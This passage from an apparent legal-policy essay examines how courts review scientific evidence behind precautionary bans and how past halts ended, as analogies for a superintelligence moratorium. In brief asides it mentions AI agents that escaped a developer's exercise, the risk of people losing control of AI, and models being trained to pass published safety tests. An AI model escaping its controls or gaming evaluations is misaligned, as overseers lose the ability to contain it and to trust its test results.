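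The judges also said they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. They only had to decide whether the agency's choice had a rational basis in the evidence, a lenient test that US lawyers call arbitrary-and-capricious review. Better evidence came later, when the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead. A halt on superintelligence could not produce this kind of evidence of its value, because nobody would see the harm it had prevented.

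The Supreme Court required more proof in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. OSHA had good evidence that heavy exposure causes leukemia, but very little evidence of harm at 10 ppm or below. It relied instead on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

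Only one study suggested that low exposure to benzene causes leukemia. In it, Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected at the normal rate. If such deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing three or more at that rate is about 1 in 900, so coincidence was unlikely. But the three workers had probably handled other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers who had breathed much more benzene.

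In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA could not act until it had found a "significant" risk that a lower exposure limit would reduce. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The agency may draw its line anywhere in that millionfold range. Only three of the nine justices signed that part of the opinion, but OSHA later adopted one in a thousand as a working guide.

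In the same passage Stevens required the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. This is easier than showing that any particular worker will probably get sick. If the agency is 60 percent sure that the risk exceeds one in a thousand, it has met the test, even though almost every worker will be fine. It may also use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support.

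OSHA could probably have passed this test. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that makes 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is much closer to the gasoline example than to the water example. The agency lost because it never said whether it considered such a risk significant. In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, it estimated that the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life, and it adopted the 1 ppm limit again.

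An AI regulator that presumed every model above a certain size to be dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would repeat OSHA's policy. US courts would probably accept that presumption only if Congress had written it into law.

### Two bans that failed in court

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam from homes and schools. Builders pumped the foam into walls as insulation, and it gave off formaldehyde gas. The commission used a computer model to estimate the cancer risk from two sets of data. In a laboratory study, 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing an average of 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde for two years. In 1,164 insulated homes, the level averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. The estimated extra cancer risk from living in such a home for nine years was between 0 and 51 in a million.

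Chief Judge Clark (1983), in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, objected to both sets of data. Residents of 827 of the homes had complained about the foam, so the measurements probably overstated the level in an ordinary house. The commission never explained why it had not tested homes at random. Clark also thought it bad science to base a precise estimate on one experiment, since tumors in 20 more or 20 fewer rats would have changed the result drastically.

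The industry offered 11 studies of some 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark recognized that these proved little. At a risk of 51 in a million, 10,000 people would have about half an extra case of cancer, too few to notice. Neither side's evidence was conclusive, and the commission lost because the law required "substantial evidence" for its ban, a stricter test than the one in the lead case.

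The objection about the homes is stronger than the one about the rats. Standard cancer tests use about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so 240 rats was a large group, and chance could hardly explain tumors in 43 percent of them. The rat study's greater weakness was that these rats breathed almost 180 times as much formaldehyde as the residents did, while rats exposed to 5.6 or 2 ppm showed no significant increase in cancer.

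The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging several factual and legal errors. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in June 1983. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in people. That finding supports the commission's suspicion of the gas but not its estimate of the cancer risk in the homes.

The same court heard the challenge to the EPA's 1989 ban on almost all asbestos products. This time the evidence of harm was strong. The agency had spent ten years on the rule and reviewed more than a hundred studies. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But the Toxic Substances Control Act required it to use the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately.

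Judge Smith (1991) found in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* that the agency had compared a ban only with having no new rules. It had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls could save. The agency had chosen the harshest option available, so it carried the heaviest burden of proof. Showing that a ban would reduce harm was not enough to meet that burden, because banning almost any product would make the world safer.

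The agency had also declined to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which cause cancer. For some products, the ban was very expensive. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that the ban would keep saving lives after 2000, the last year the agency had counted, but Smith would not let it rely so heavily on benefits it could have estimated but had not.

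Under this ruling, an agency would have to estimate the costs and benefits of each milder option, starting with the mildest. According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the statute a dead letter. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The agency still considers cost when it chooses among restrictions.

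In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos American companies still imported. Industry groups thought the ban went too far, a steelworkers' union and public health groups thought it did not go far enough, and both sides sued. On November 19, 2026, Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had standing, meaning a direct enough injury to bring the case.

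The ban therefore remains in force. It is the first asbestos ban under this law to outlast an appeal (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*), but the judges never ruled on the evidence for it. The 2016 change has not made such rules safe from challenge. In September 2026 the same court threw out the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the risk determination behind it (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). That rule prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the others under strict controls (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

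The objection about substitutes would matter for AI too. If a halt led people to rely on older models with weaker safeguards, or on models from countries not taking part in the halt, a regulator would have to count those dangers as well.

### Europe's line between risk and conjecture

European judges have based the threshold on the quality of the evidence instead of the size of the risk. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related antibiotics that doctors kept for serious infections less effective. The EU's committee on animal nutrition had reviewed evidence from Denmark and found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued.

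In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic used in animal feed. It said that regulators may not demand zero risk or act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. But they need not wait for conclusive proof, or for people to fall ill, if the data available at the time adequately support the concern. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in animals and in people and knew that bacteria can exchange the genes for resistance, but they had not shown that farmers' use of the drug was making human infections harder to treat.

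This standard has no numerical threshold, and regulators do not have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. OSHA's first benzene limit would probably have met the standard, because benzene was a known carcinogen and respectable scientists believed that no dose was safe. The formaldehyde ban might have met it too.

A halt on agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's exercise in July 2026 would also rest on more than conjecture. A general ban on superintelligence would be closer to conjecture, because the evidence is weakest for the last step, people's inability to recover control. The virginiamycin case also had a gap in the evidence for the final harm, but the EU could judge how serious that harm would be from long experience of other resistant infections.

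### Checking the reasoning without redoing the science

The WTO's Appellate Body explained how closely a tribunal should look in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the second hormones dispute. The panel had compared its experts' opinions and sided with those it found most convincing. The Appellate Body said this went too far, because a panel's job is to review the government's risk assessment, not to produce a better one. It set out four steps:

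1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure.
2. Check that it comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment support the measure.

Australia tested the third step two years later. It had kept out New Zealand's apples since 1921, mainly because it feared fire blight. In 2007 it offered to admit them under strict conditions, based on a long assessment that estimated the probability of each step from a New Zealand orchard to an infected Australian tree. Where data were lacking, officials used expert judgment. Australia argued that a tribunal should accept such judgments if they fell within the range scientists would consider legitimate.

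In *Australia – Apples* (2010), the Appellate Body refused to extend that leniency beyond the science an assessor starts with to the assessor's own reasoning. Officials had to explain how they reached their figures, including those for the intermediate steps.

One of the flaws the panel found was in how the officials modelled negligible events, meaning events that would almost certainly never happen. They gave such an event a probability between zero and one in a million and treated every value in that range as equally likely, so the average was one in two million. If exporters ship 100 million apples a year, the event happens 50 times a year in the officials' model. AI assessors could easily make the same mistake. For an AI system that answers a billion requests a day, a probability of one in two million per request means 500 failures a day.

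The third step is harder to separate from redoing the science than the Appellate Body suggests. Judges usually cannot tell whether a conclusion follows from technical evidence unless a scientist explains it, and the explanation may include the scientist's own view of the risk. Still, the step gives a losing government something to correct. After losing its case, Australia reviewed its conditions on New Zealand's apples and admitted them in 2011.

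### Deference in other courts

American judges have sometimes checked the science much less closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that reactor waste, once sealed in a permanent repository, would release nothing harmful, although no such repository existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) the Supreme Court unanimously let the assumption stand. It said that when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science, a court must generally be "at its most deferential". It also noted that the commission had disclosed the assumption's uncertainty and used pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis.

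More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to test the prediction. The case is a warning for supporters of an AI halt, because judges defer to regulators that permit an activity as much as to those that restrict it. If an AI department predicted that a new model would be safe and explained its reasoning fairly well, judges might uphold the decision even if they had doubts.

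Peel's view that American and European courts mostly defer to regulators fits the cases on lead, nuclear waste and virginiamycin well, but it fits the Fifth Circuit's rulings on formaldehyde and asbestos less well, partly because Congress had set a stricter test for the laws at issue.

Judges have also disagreed about whether they should examine science at all. In the lead case, the D.C. Circuit said the more technical a dispute is, the harder a court must work to understand it, though only to check that the agency acted rationally. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to assess scientific evidence. He wanted courts to make sure agencies used fair and open procedures, so that other scientists could find any mistakes.

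The International Court of Justice took an intermediate approach to reviewing science in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The whaling treaty lets governments license the killing of whales for scientific research despite a moratorium on commercial whaling, and Australia argued that Japan was abusing this exception. The judges asked whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without deciding whether the research was good science or whether Japan's officials were sincere.

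Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. By the time of the judgment it had killed about 3,600 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it said its research could still succeed. From this the judges inferred that science had not determined the original targets. Japan had also made little effort to find out whether nonlethal methods would work, and it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the program was not for purposes of scientific research. The judges could rule this way without settling any disputed question of whale biology.

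The most recent European example depended on a single calculation. In 2019 the European Commission classified some titanium dioxide powders, used as a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The main evidence was a study in which rats developed lung tumors. Rats can develop tumors when almost any dust overloads their lungs, so the EU's Risk Assessment Committee calculated how much of the lungs' clearing capacity the particles had taken up, using the density of single particles. But the particles form clumps with gaps between them, and a clump that is half as dense takes up twice the space for the same weight. The rats' lungs may therefore have been much more overloaded than the committee thought.

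The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The higher court thought the General Court had gone too far in reviewing the science in places, but agreed that the committee had not considered every relevant factor when it evaluated the study. Under this approach, a regulator has wide freedom to weigh the evidence but cannot leave out something that could change the answer.

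### Minority opinions and the choice of experts

None of these courts requires a regulator to follow the majority of scientists. In the first hormones dispute, the Appellate Body said that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources, especially when the danger is grave. But one expert's estimate unsupported by studies, like George Lucier's on hormones, is not enough. The US Supreme Court held in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts, even if a judge finds the others more persuasive. In *Pfizer*, the General Court let European officials depart from their scientific committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality.

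A minority view can therefore support either imposing a halt on AI or lifting one. If most researchers thought a new model was too dangerous and a few respected ones disagreed, a regulator who sided with the few might win in court. The Future of Life Institute's demand for "broad scientific consensus" would rule this out. It resembles an old American rule that allowed scientific testimony only if the method behind it was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court dropped that rule for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, and told judges to also consider whether anyone had tested the method, how often it gave wrong answers and whether other scientists had reviewed it. This test would be hard to meet in AI safety, because researchers have not yet agreed on which methods are reliable.

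Tribunals find their experts in different ways. WTO panels usually ask international organizations and the two sides for names, require candidates to disclose their interests, and let either side object. Before the International Court of Justice, governments mostly bring their own experts. In the case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the judges complained that scientists had appeared as advocates, so nobody could question them as witnesses. Questioning by lawyers helped in the whaling case, where Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that the Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated their sample sizes.

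The leading ruling on expert bias comes from *US – Continued Suspension*. Two of the panel's experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in an international committee's evaluations, which found the hormones safe. The European assessments in dispute rejected the committee's conclusions, so the panel was in effect asking the two scientists to judge criticism of their own work. The panel thought their knowledge would be useful, but the Appellate Body held that the appointments gave reasonable grounds to doubt the experts' impartiality and were unfair to the Europeans. It did not have to find that either scientist was actually biased.

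### When the experts work for the companies

Judges defer to regulators mainly because regulators know more about the subject. In frontier AI, developers employ many of the top experts and hold much of the evidence, while a new federal department would start with few comparable specialists. If its staff adopted a company's assessment without checking it, a judge who deferred to the department would in effect be deferring to the company. A court could reasonably require the department to show that its own staff or independent scientists had checked the most important parts of the assessment.

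Company research can still have value. The Appellate Body asks in its second step whether a source is respected and qualified, and many company researchers are. But their employers gain from a favorable answer, so a reviewer should examine their methods closely. Reviewers can draw several checks from the cases that do not require repeating the experiments.

| Question for the reviewer | Where judges asked it | How an AI assessment could fail |
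|---|---|---|
| Does the sample represent ordinary use? | Formaldehyde | It estimates how often a model fails from the incidents users chose to report |
| Did the size of the study follow from its aim? | Whaling | It runs 1,000 trials because the last assessment did |
| Did the assessors consider every relevant factor? | Titanium dioxide | It tests a model without the tools customers will give it |
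| Can outsiders follow the expert judgments? | New Zealand apples | It calls sabotage "very unlikely" and gives no reasons |
| Did anyone compare milder options? | Asbestos | It considers a full release and a ban but not limited access |

A reviewer needs the underlying records to ask most of these questions, and companies may call those records trade secrets. In 2019 the EU's General Court rejected a similar objection over glyphosate, a weedkiller. It ruled that the European Food Safety Authority could not withhold manufacturers' unpublished studies of the chemical's toxicity and cancer risk to protect their commercial interests, because the public has an overriding interest in information about emissions into the environment. Full publication would be riskier for AI, since some test results could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass a published test. A regulator could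 instead publish the methods and general findings and show the rest to independent reviewers who are bound to keep it secret.

Those reviewers would be hard to find. Under the hormones ruling, someone who helped write a developer's assessment could not advise a tribunal on it. Many former employees own shares in their old companies, staff at rival companies have interests of their own, and some academics depend on developers for funding or access to models. A developer would also object to a scientist who had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, but that objection is weaker, because having a general opinion about superintelligence is less of a conflict than judging one's own work. If a tribunal excluded everyone with any connection to the dispute, it might be left with people who had never worked on a frontier model. It would probably do better to appoint several experts with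 different connections, disclose those connections, and let both sides question the experts in public.

In the United States, how closely judges review a decision would also depend on who made it. If Congress banned superintelligence, judges would normally ask only whether lawmakers could have had a rational reason for the ban, and would not demand studies. A developer might persuade them to examine the ban more closely by arguing that it restricted speech. Decisions by the new department about particular models would face the kind of review described above. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would interpret "superintelligence" without deferring to the department. They could still defer to its findings about what a model can do.

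Some decisions might never reach a judge. A company that cannot train its model can usually show a direct injury, although even the industry groups in the 2026 asbestos case failed to prove one. A citizen who fears that a newly approved model will escape human control would find it much harder to bring a case, because American courts generally require a concrete and imminent injury, and everyone shares the danger. US courts would therefore review refusals to lift a halt more often than decisions to lift one, although advocates of a halt think wrongly lifting it would be by far the worse mistake.

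## How earlier halts with scientific conditions ended

A judge can strike down a halt, but someone else usually decides when the condition for lifting it has been met. Since the 1970s, governments and courts have halted commercial whaling, new nuclear plants in California, most uses of silicone breast implants, federal funding for some virus research, and two genetically modified crops in the Philippines. US officials ended the restriction on implants after 14 years and the pause on virus research after three. The whaling moratorium has lasted 40 years and the California law 50. The Philippine order dates from 2024 and was still in force at the end of 2025.

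### Commercial whaling

Governments set catch limits for whales through the International Whaling Commission (IWC), under a 1946 treaty. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The IWC, which then had 14 members, refused because it thought separate limits for each species and stock were more practical, as the editorial *Whither Whaling?* recounts. It cut catches and adopted a new way of calculating limits, but scientists often lacked the data it required. In 1982 the IWC voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1986 season.

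The clause, reprinted by the California Coastal Commission (2010), requires the IWC to keep the zero catch limits "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", to assess their effect on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and to consider other limits. It makes the IWC the decision-maker and sets a deadline, but it includes no test for changing the limits, such as a number of whales that would be enough. A government that considered new limits and voted against them would have complied fully.

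The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) gives two reasons for the vote. Governments could not agree on catch limits because the science was uncertain, and they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could reduce the uncertainty, but it could not settle the moral disagreement.

The IWC's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a catch limit from survey estimates of a whale population and records of past catches. The limit is lower when the estimate is less certain, and it is zero for a population below 54 percent of its size before whaling. The scientists tested the formula by simulating a century of hunting on imaginary populations. It had to protect the whales even in simulations where the surveys were biased or hunters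 had hidden part of their past catch. These tests were strong evidence because they did not depend on anyone knowing the true number of whales.

The International Whaling Commission declined to adopt the procedure in 1993, and Philip Hammond, who chaired its scientific committee, resigned in protest. The commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the procedure completed the main scientific part of the work. The scientists had also answered the concerns raised in a review by the US fisheries service. But the resolution barred use of the procedure until governments had agreed on inspections and observers, rules to keep total catches within the limits, and treaty text covering all of this.

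Governments had good reason to want inspectors, because a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if ships ignore it. They had just learned that the Soviet Union had greatly underreported its catches, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Other additions are harder to defend. The scientists had advised that adjusting the formula further for environmental change would bring little advantage, but the resolution still allowed pollution and climate research to affect other parts of the scheme.

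In 2001 governments were still arguing about how many observers to put on whaling ships, how closely to track the ships, how quickly crews should report each kill, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. By 2002 they were also arguing about animal welfare data. The International Whaling Commission accepted in 2006 that the talks had reached an impasse. In 2018 it declared, by 40 votes to 27, that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity, which is not a scientific finding about whale stocks.

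Supporters of whaling regard this as a broken promise. In *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, Morishita and Goodman (2011) argue that the clause neither bans whaling permanently nor condemns it. They are right about the wording, but the clause doesn't oblige anyone to vote for new limits either.

The voting rule has also helped keep the moratorium in place. Setting or changing catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast, which made the moratorium hard to adopt in 1982 and has made it hard to lift since. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could block a new limit, whatever the scientists advised.

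Some countries did not wait for the moratorium to end. Norway had objected to it, which exempted Norway from the ban under the treaty, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan hunted for years under the exception for scientific research, the practice the International Court of Justice ruled on in 2014. It then left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Three countries still hunt whales despite the ban, according to Kämmerer's *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)* (2026).

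The latest attempt to reopen the question of commercial whaling failed in Hobart, Tasmania, in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a way to resume commercial hunting. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the resolution's supporters failed to get it passed, and Grenada withdrew it on the last day.

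The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues could face the same problem, because researchers might agree on a training method that seemed safe while governments still disagreed about how to check that developers were using it. The treaty would at least begin with monitored computing facilities, so inspectors would have years of practice before anyone proposed resuming development. But counting the operations in a training run is probably much easier than verifying that a developer has followed a safety method.

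### New nuclear plants in California

California's law sets the most precise condition of the five for ending a halt. Since 1976 it has barred new nuclear plants, except those at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, until the state's energy commission finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the federal government has approved it. A disposal site doesn't have to be open. The commission must then report its finding and reasons to the Legislature, according to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*. Either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding.

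The condition thus has a test, a judge and a procedure, but nobody has met it in 50 years, mainly because approval has to come from the federal government, not from anyone in California. In 1987 the federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would study. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded in 2014 that the proposed repository would meet the safety requirements for the period after its closure. By then the Obama administration had tried to withdraw the project and Congress had stopped funding it. The staff recommended against authorizing construction because the government also lacked the necessary rights to land and water. Finland has since built a deep repository for spent fuel, but Finnish approval does not count under the California law.

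Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that had hoped to build several plants along the coast, challenged the law in the US Supreme Court and lost in 1983. Under federal law, only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so California could not defend the ban as a safety measure. Although the ban's condition reads like a scientific test of safety, the Court upheld it as an economic measure, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become unexpectedly expensive or have to shut down.

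The Court also ruled on the unsolved problem of reactor waste that year in *Baltimore Gas & Electric*. Federal regulators let reactors run while the government looked for a solution, while California refused new reactors until the government found one. The Court allowed both approaches, but neither produced a repository.

Opponents of the ban have mostly tried to repeal it instead of meeting its condition. In April 2026 a committee of the California Assembly killed the latest repeal effort, after about half a dozen failures in twenty years, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supports the ban, as does the Committee to Bridge the Gap. The committee's director said in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that the country is no closer to a responsible solution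 for spent fuel than it was in 1976. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) argues that the ban must end because the state needs reliable power.

Repealing California's ban on new nuclear plants might change little. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, an environmentalist who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon, as saying that no California utility or independent producer has had "the slightest interest" in building more plants at such a cost. If he is right, the ban has lasted partly because few companies would gain from ending it. A halt on frontier AI would face more opposition, because several of the world's richest companies would be trying to end it from the first day.

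### Golden Rice and insect-resistant eggplant

In the Philippine case, which concerned Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, a court wrote the condition for lifting the halt. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and its developers hope it will reduce vitamin A deficiency among people who eat mostly rice. Bt eggplant makes a soil bacterium's protein, which kills a common pest. Two public institutions, the Philippine Rice Research Institute and the University of the Philippines Los Baños, developed the crops locally, and regulators had approved both for commercial planting by October 2022. Greenpeace, MASIPAG (a network of farmers and scientists) and other groups went to court to stop the crops.

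In *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (2024), decided on April 17, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the commercial permit for the rice and prohibited planting of both crops until government agencies "submit proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The court found that regulators were not independently monitoring the crops and that permits for food use and commercial planting no longer expired. It also found that the committee that endorsed the rice's field trial in Isabela province had no local elected official when the institute applied, although the rules required one.

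Agencies can correct failings like these, but "proof of safety" is harder to provide, because the court also relied on conflicting scientific views and the lack of full scientific certainty. The regulators had already assessed and approved the crops, and the court did not explain what further study would be enough. Yet the same judgment cites a rule that anyone asking a court to supervise officials should propose "clear and judicially verifiable parameters", based on empirical proof, for when the supervision will end. Unlike the requirement to prove safety, the order to set up monitoring comes close to that standard.

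The original order also froze every application to test, plant or import any genetically modified organism until the agencies had improved their monitoring and risk assessment. That would have blocked new contained experiments and field trials, which can produce evidence about safety. According to the Inquirer, the court deleted this part in August 2024 to avoid violating the right to due process, and kept the rest.

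The country's Supreme Court had faced the research problem before. In 2013 the Court of Appeals stopped field trials of the eggplant, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2015. Seven months later it reversed itself because the trials were already over. It added that ruling on the merits would needlessly delay further research, and that the trial data might be useful for later studies. The developers then used the data in their applications, and the 2024 ruling stopped the crops again.

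PhilRice, the Philippine rice institute, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the 2024 ruling. In *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists*, the country's science academy, NAST PHL, called the ruling an unnecessary delay of overdue innovations. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the stoppage had also held up government projects to distribute the crops, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Farmers were meanwhile growing genetically engineered corn on 741,000 hectares.

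ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for commercial planting in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG wants that rice suspended too and says the safety rules are still weak. If the court was right about the monitoring, it is hard to see why a new rice should go ahead under the same system. A halt on named AI models would have the same gap, because a developer could switch to a similar model with a different name.

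In the autumn of 2026, ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, held a workshop on them for Philippine judges with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. Representatives of the Supreme Court took part. Judges do need to learn the science, but a tribunal that has to decide whether a product is safe should not depend on the product's promoters to teach it.

### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons used silicone breast implants before the US had a system for approving medical devices. When Congress created one in 1976, makers of existing types of device could keep selling them under a lighter review. The FDA moved implants into its highest risk class in 1988, but it did not ask the makers for full applications until April 1991, according to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*. In 1992 it decided that the makers had not shown the implants to be safe. It limited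 their use to women who needed reconstruction, for example after cancer surgery, or who needed to replace an existing implant.

The law on medical devices already set the condition for lifting the halt on silicone breast implants, which was "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Makers had to supply the evidence, and the FDA judged it. The public most feared that silicone caused cancer or diseases of the immune system. *Silicone Implant Postapproval Studies*, in Plastic Surgery Practice, summarizes the evidence: many independent studies, including a report by the Institute of Medicine, found no convincing evidence that it did.

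The Institute of Medicine published its report in 1999, but the restriction lasted seven more years. The FDA still wanted to know how long the implants lasted and what happened to women when one ruptured. In January 2004 it turned down an application that its outside advisers had narrowly supported, and asked for more data on these points. Its requests resembled the whaling commission's growing list of demands, but the makers could answer the FDA's questions by following patients, and they did.

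The FDA approved implants from two companies, Allergan and Mentor, in November 2006. Evidence had kept accumulating because the restriction was only partial. According to the FDA's *Allergan Natrelle*, women who had reconstruction or replacement between 1992 and 2006 took part in a study of safety and performance. Their results might not apply fully to healthy women who wanted larger breasts, but they were better than no results. An AI regulator could get evidence in a similar way by allowing a restricted model for a few valuable uses, such as medical research, though a dangerous model might also harm people who had not agreed to use it.

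Diana Zuckerman, a critic of silicone breast implants, protested that the FDA had found them only "reasonably safe". In *FDA Approves Silicone Breast Implants Despite Safety Concerns* (2006), she predicted that a woman who kept her implants for 25 years would need them removed at least once. "Reasonably safe" was close to what the law required, so her protest was about how much risk the law should accept.

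As a condition of approval, each company had to follow about 40,000 women for ten years and continue its original, smaller study. By 2011 Allergan had two-year data for 71 percent of the women in its large study. Mentor had three-year data for only 21 percent, according to the FDA's *Mentor MemoryGel*.

Such gaps matter most for rare harms. Suppose a complication affects one woman in 10,000 within three years. A company that followed 40,000 women would expect four cases. With data on 21 percent of them, or 8,400 women, it would expect 0.84 cases and would have about a 43 percent chance of seeing none. The estimate could be even worse if women with problems were more likely to switch doctors and drop out of the study.

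In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and an uncommon lymphoma, identified mainly from doctors' case reports and other regulators' information. Allergan recalled its textured implants in 2019 at the FDA's request. Silicone implants remain on sale, so the original restriction ended for good, but the decision to lift it was supposed to depend on safety evidence, some of which came years later.

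### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In the most controversial experiments, scientists make a virus more contagious or deadly to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main federal funder of medical research in the US. According to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the US government announced on October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, that it would pause funding for projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air. Scientists with private or foreign funding could legally continue.

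The NIH, as quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, said the funding pause for gain-of-function research would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led the government to adopt a new policy. Nobody had to show that the experiments were safe. A federal advisory board on biosecurity led the process and drew on a long analysis of risks and benefits that the government had commissioned. The Department of Health and Human Services then wrote a framework that requires independent experts to review the most dangerous proposals before the department considers them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that the NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the day the department published the framework.

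BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes the framework as a condition for lifting the ban. The government could meet this condition by itself, which helps explain why this halt was the shortest of those that ended. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the result, but some thought important questions were still open, such as how journals should report the findings.

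The settlement did not last. The COVID-19 pandemic began two years later, and people argued bitterly over whether a laboratory accident had caused it. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had finished a stricter policy, due within 120 days. The order also cut off funding for such research in countries like China and Iran. The 2014 pause had ended with new rules but no new finding about safety, so a president who distrusted the rules had little reason to consider the question settled.

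Like the virus pause, the temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar superintelligence bill would end with new rules. The virus pause suggests that such a condition can be met fairly quickly, and that meeting it may persuade very few of the people who wanted the halt.

### Editing human embryos

The closest precedent for the Future of Life Institute's statement is a statement by the organizers of a gene-editing summit, rather than a law. The US science and medicine academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held the summit in December 2015, as the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recounts. The organizers called any clinical use of "germline" editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that future generations inherit the result, irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant safety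 and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application", according to the text reprinted in Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*. The Future of Life Institute's statement sets similar conditions of safety and public approval.

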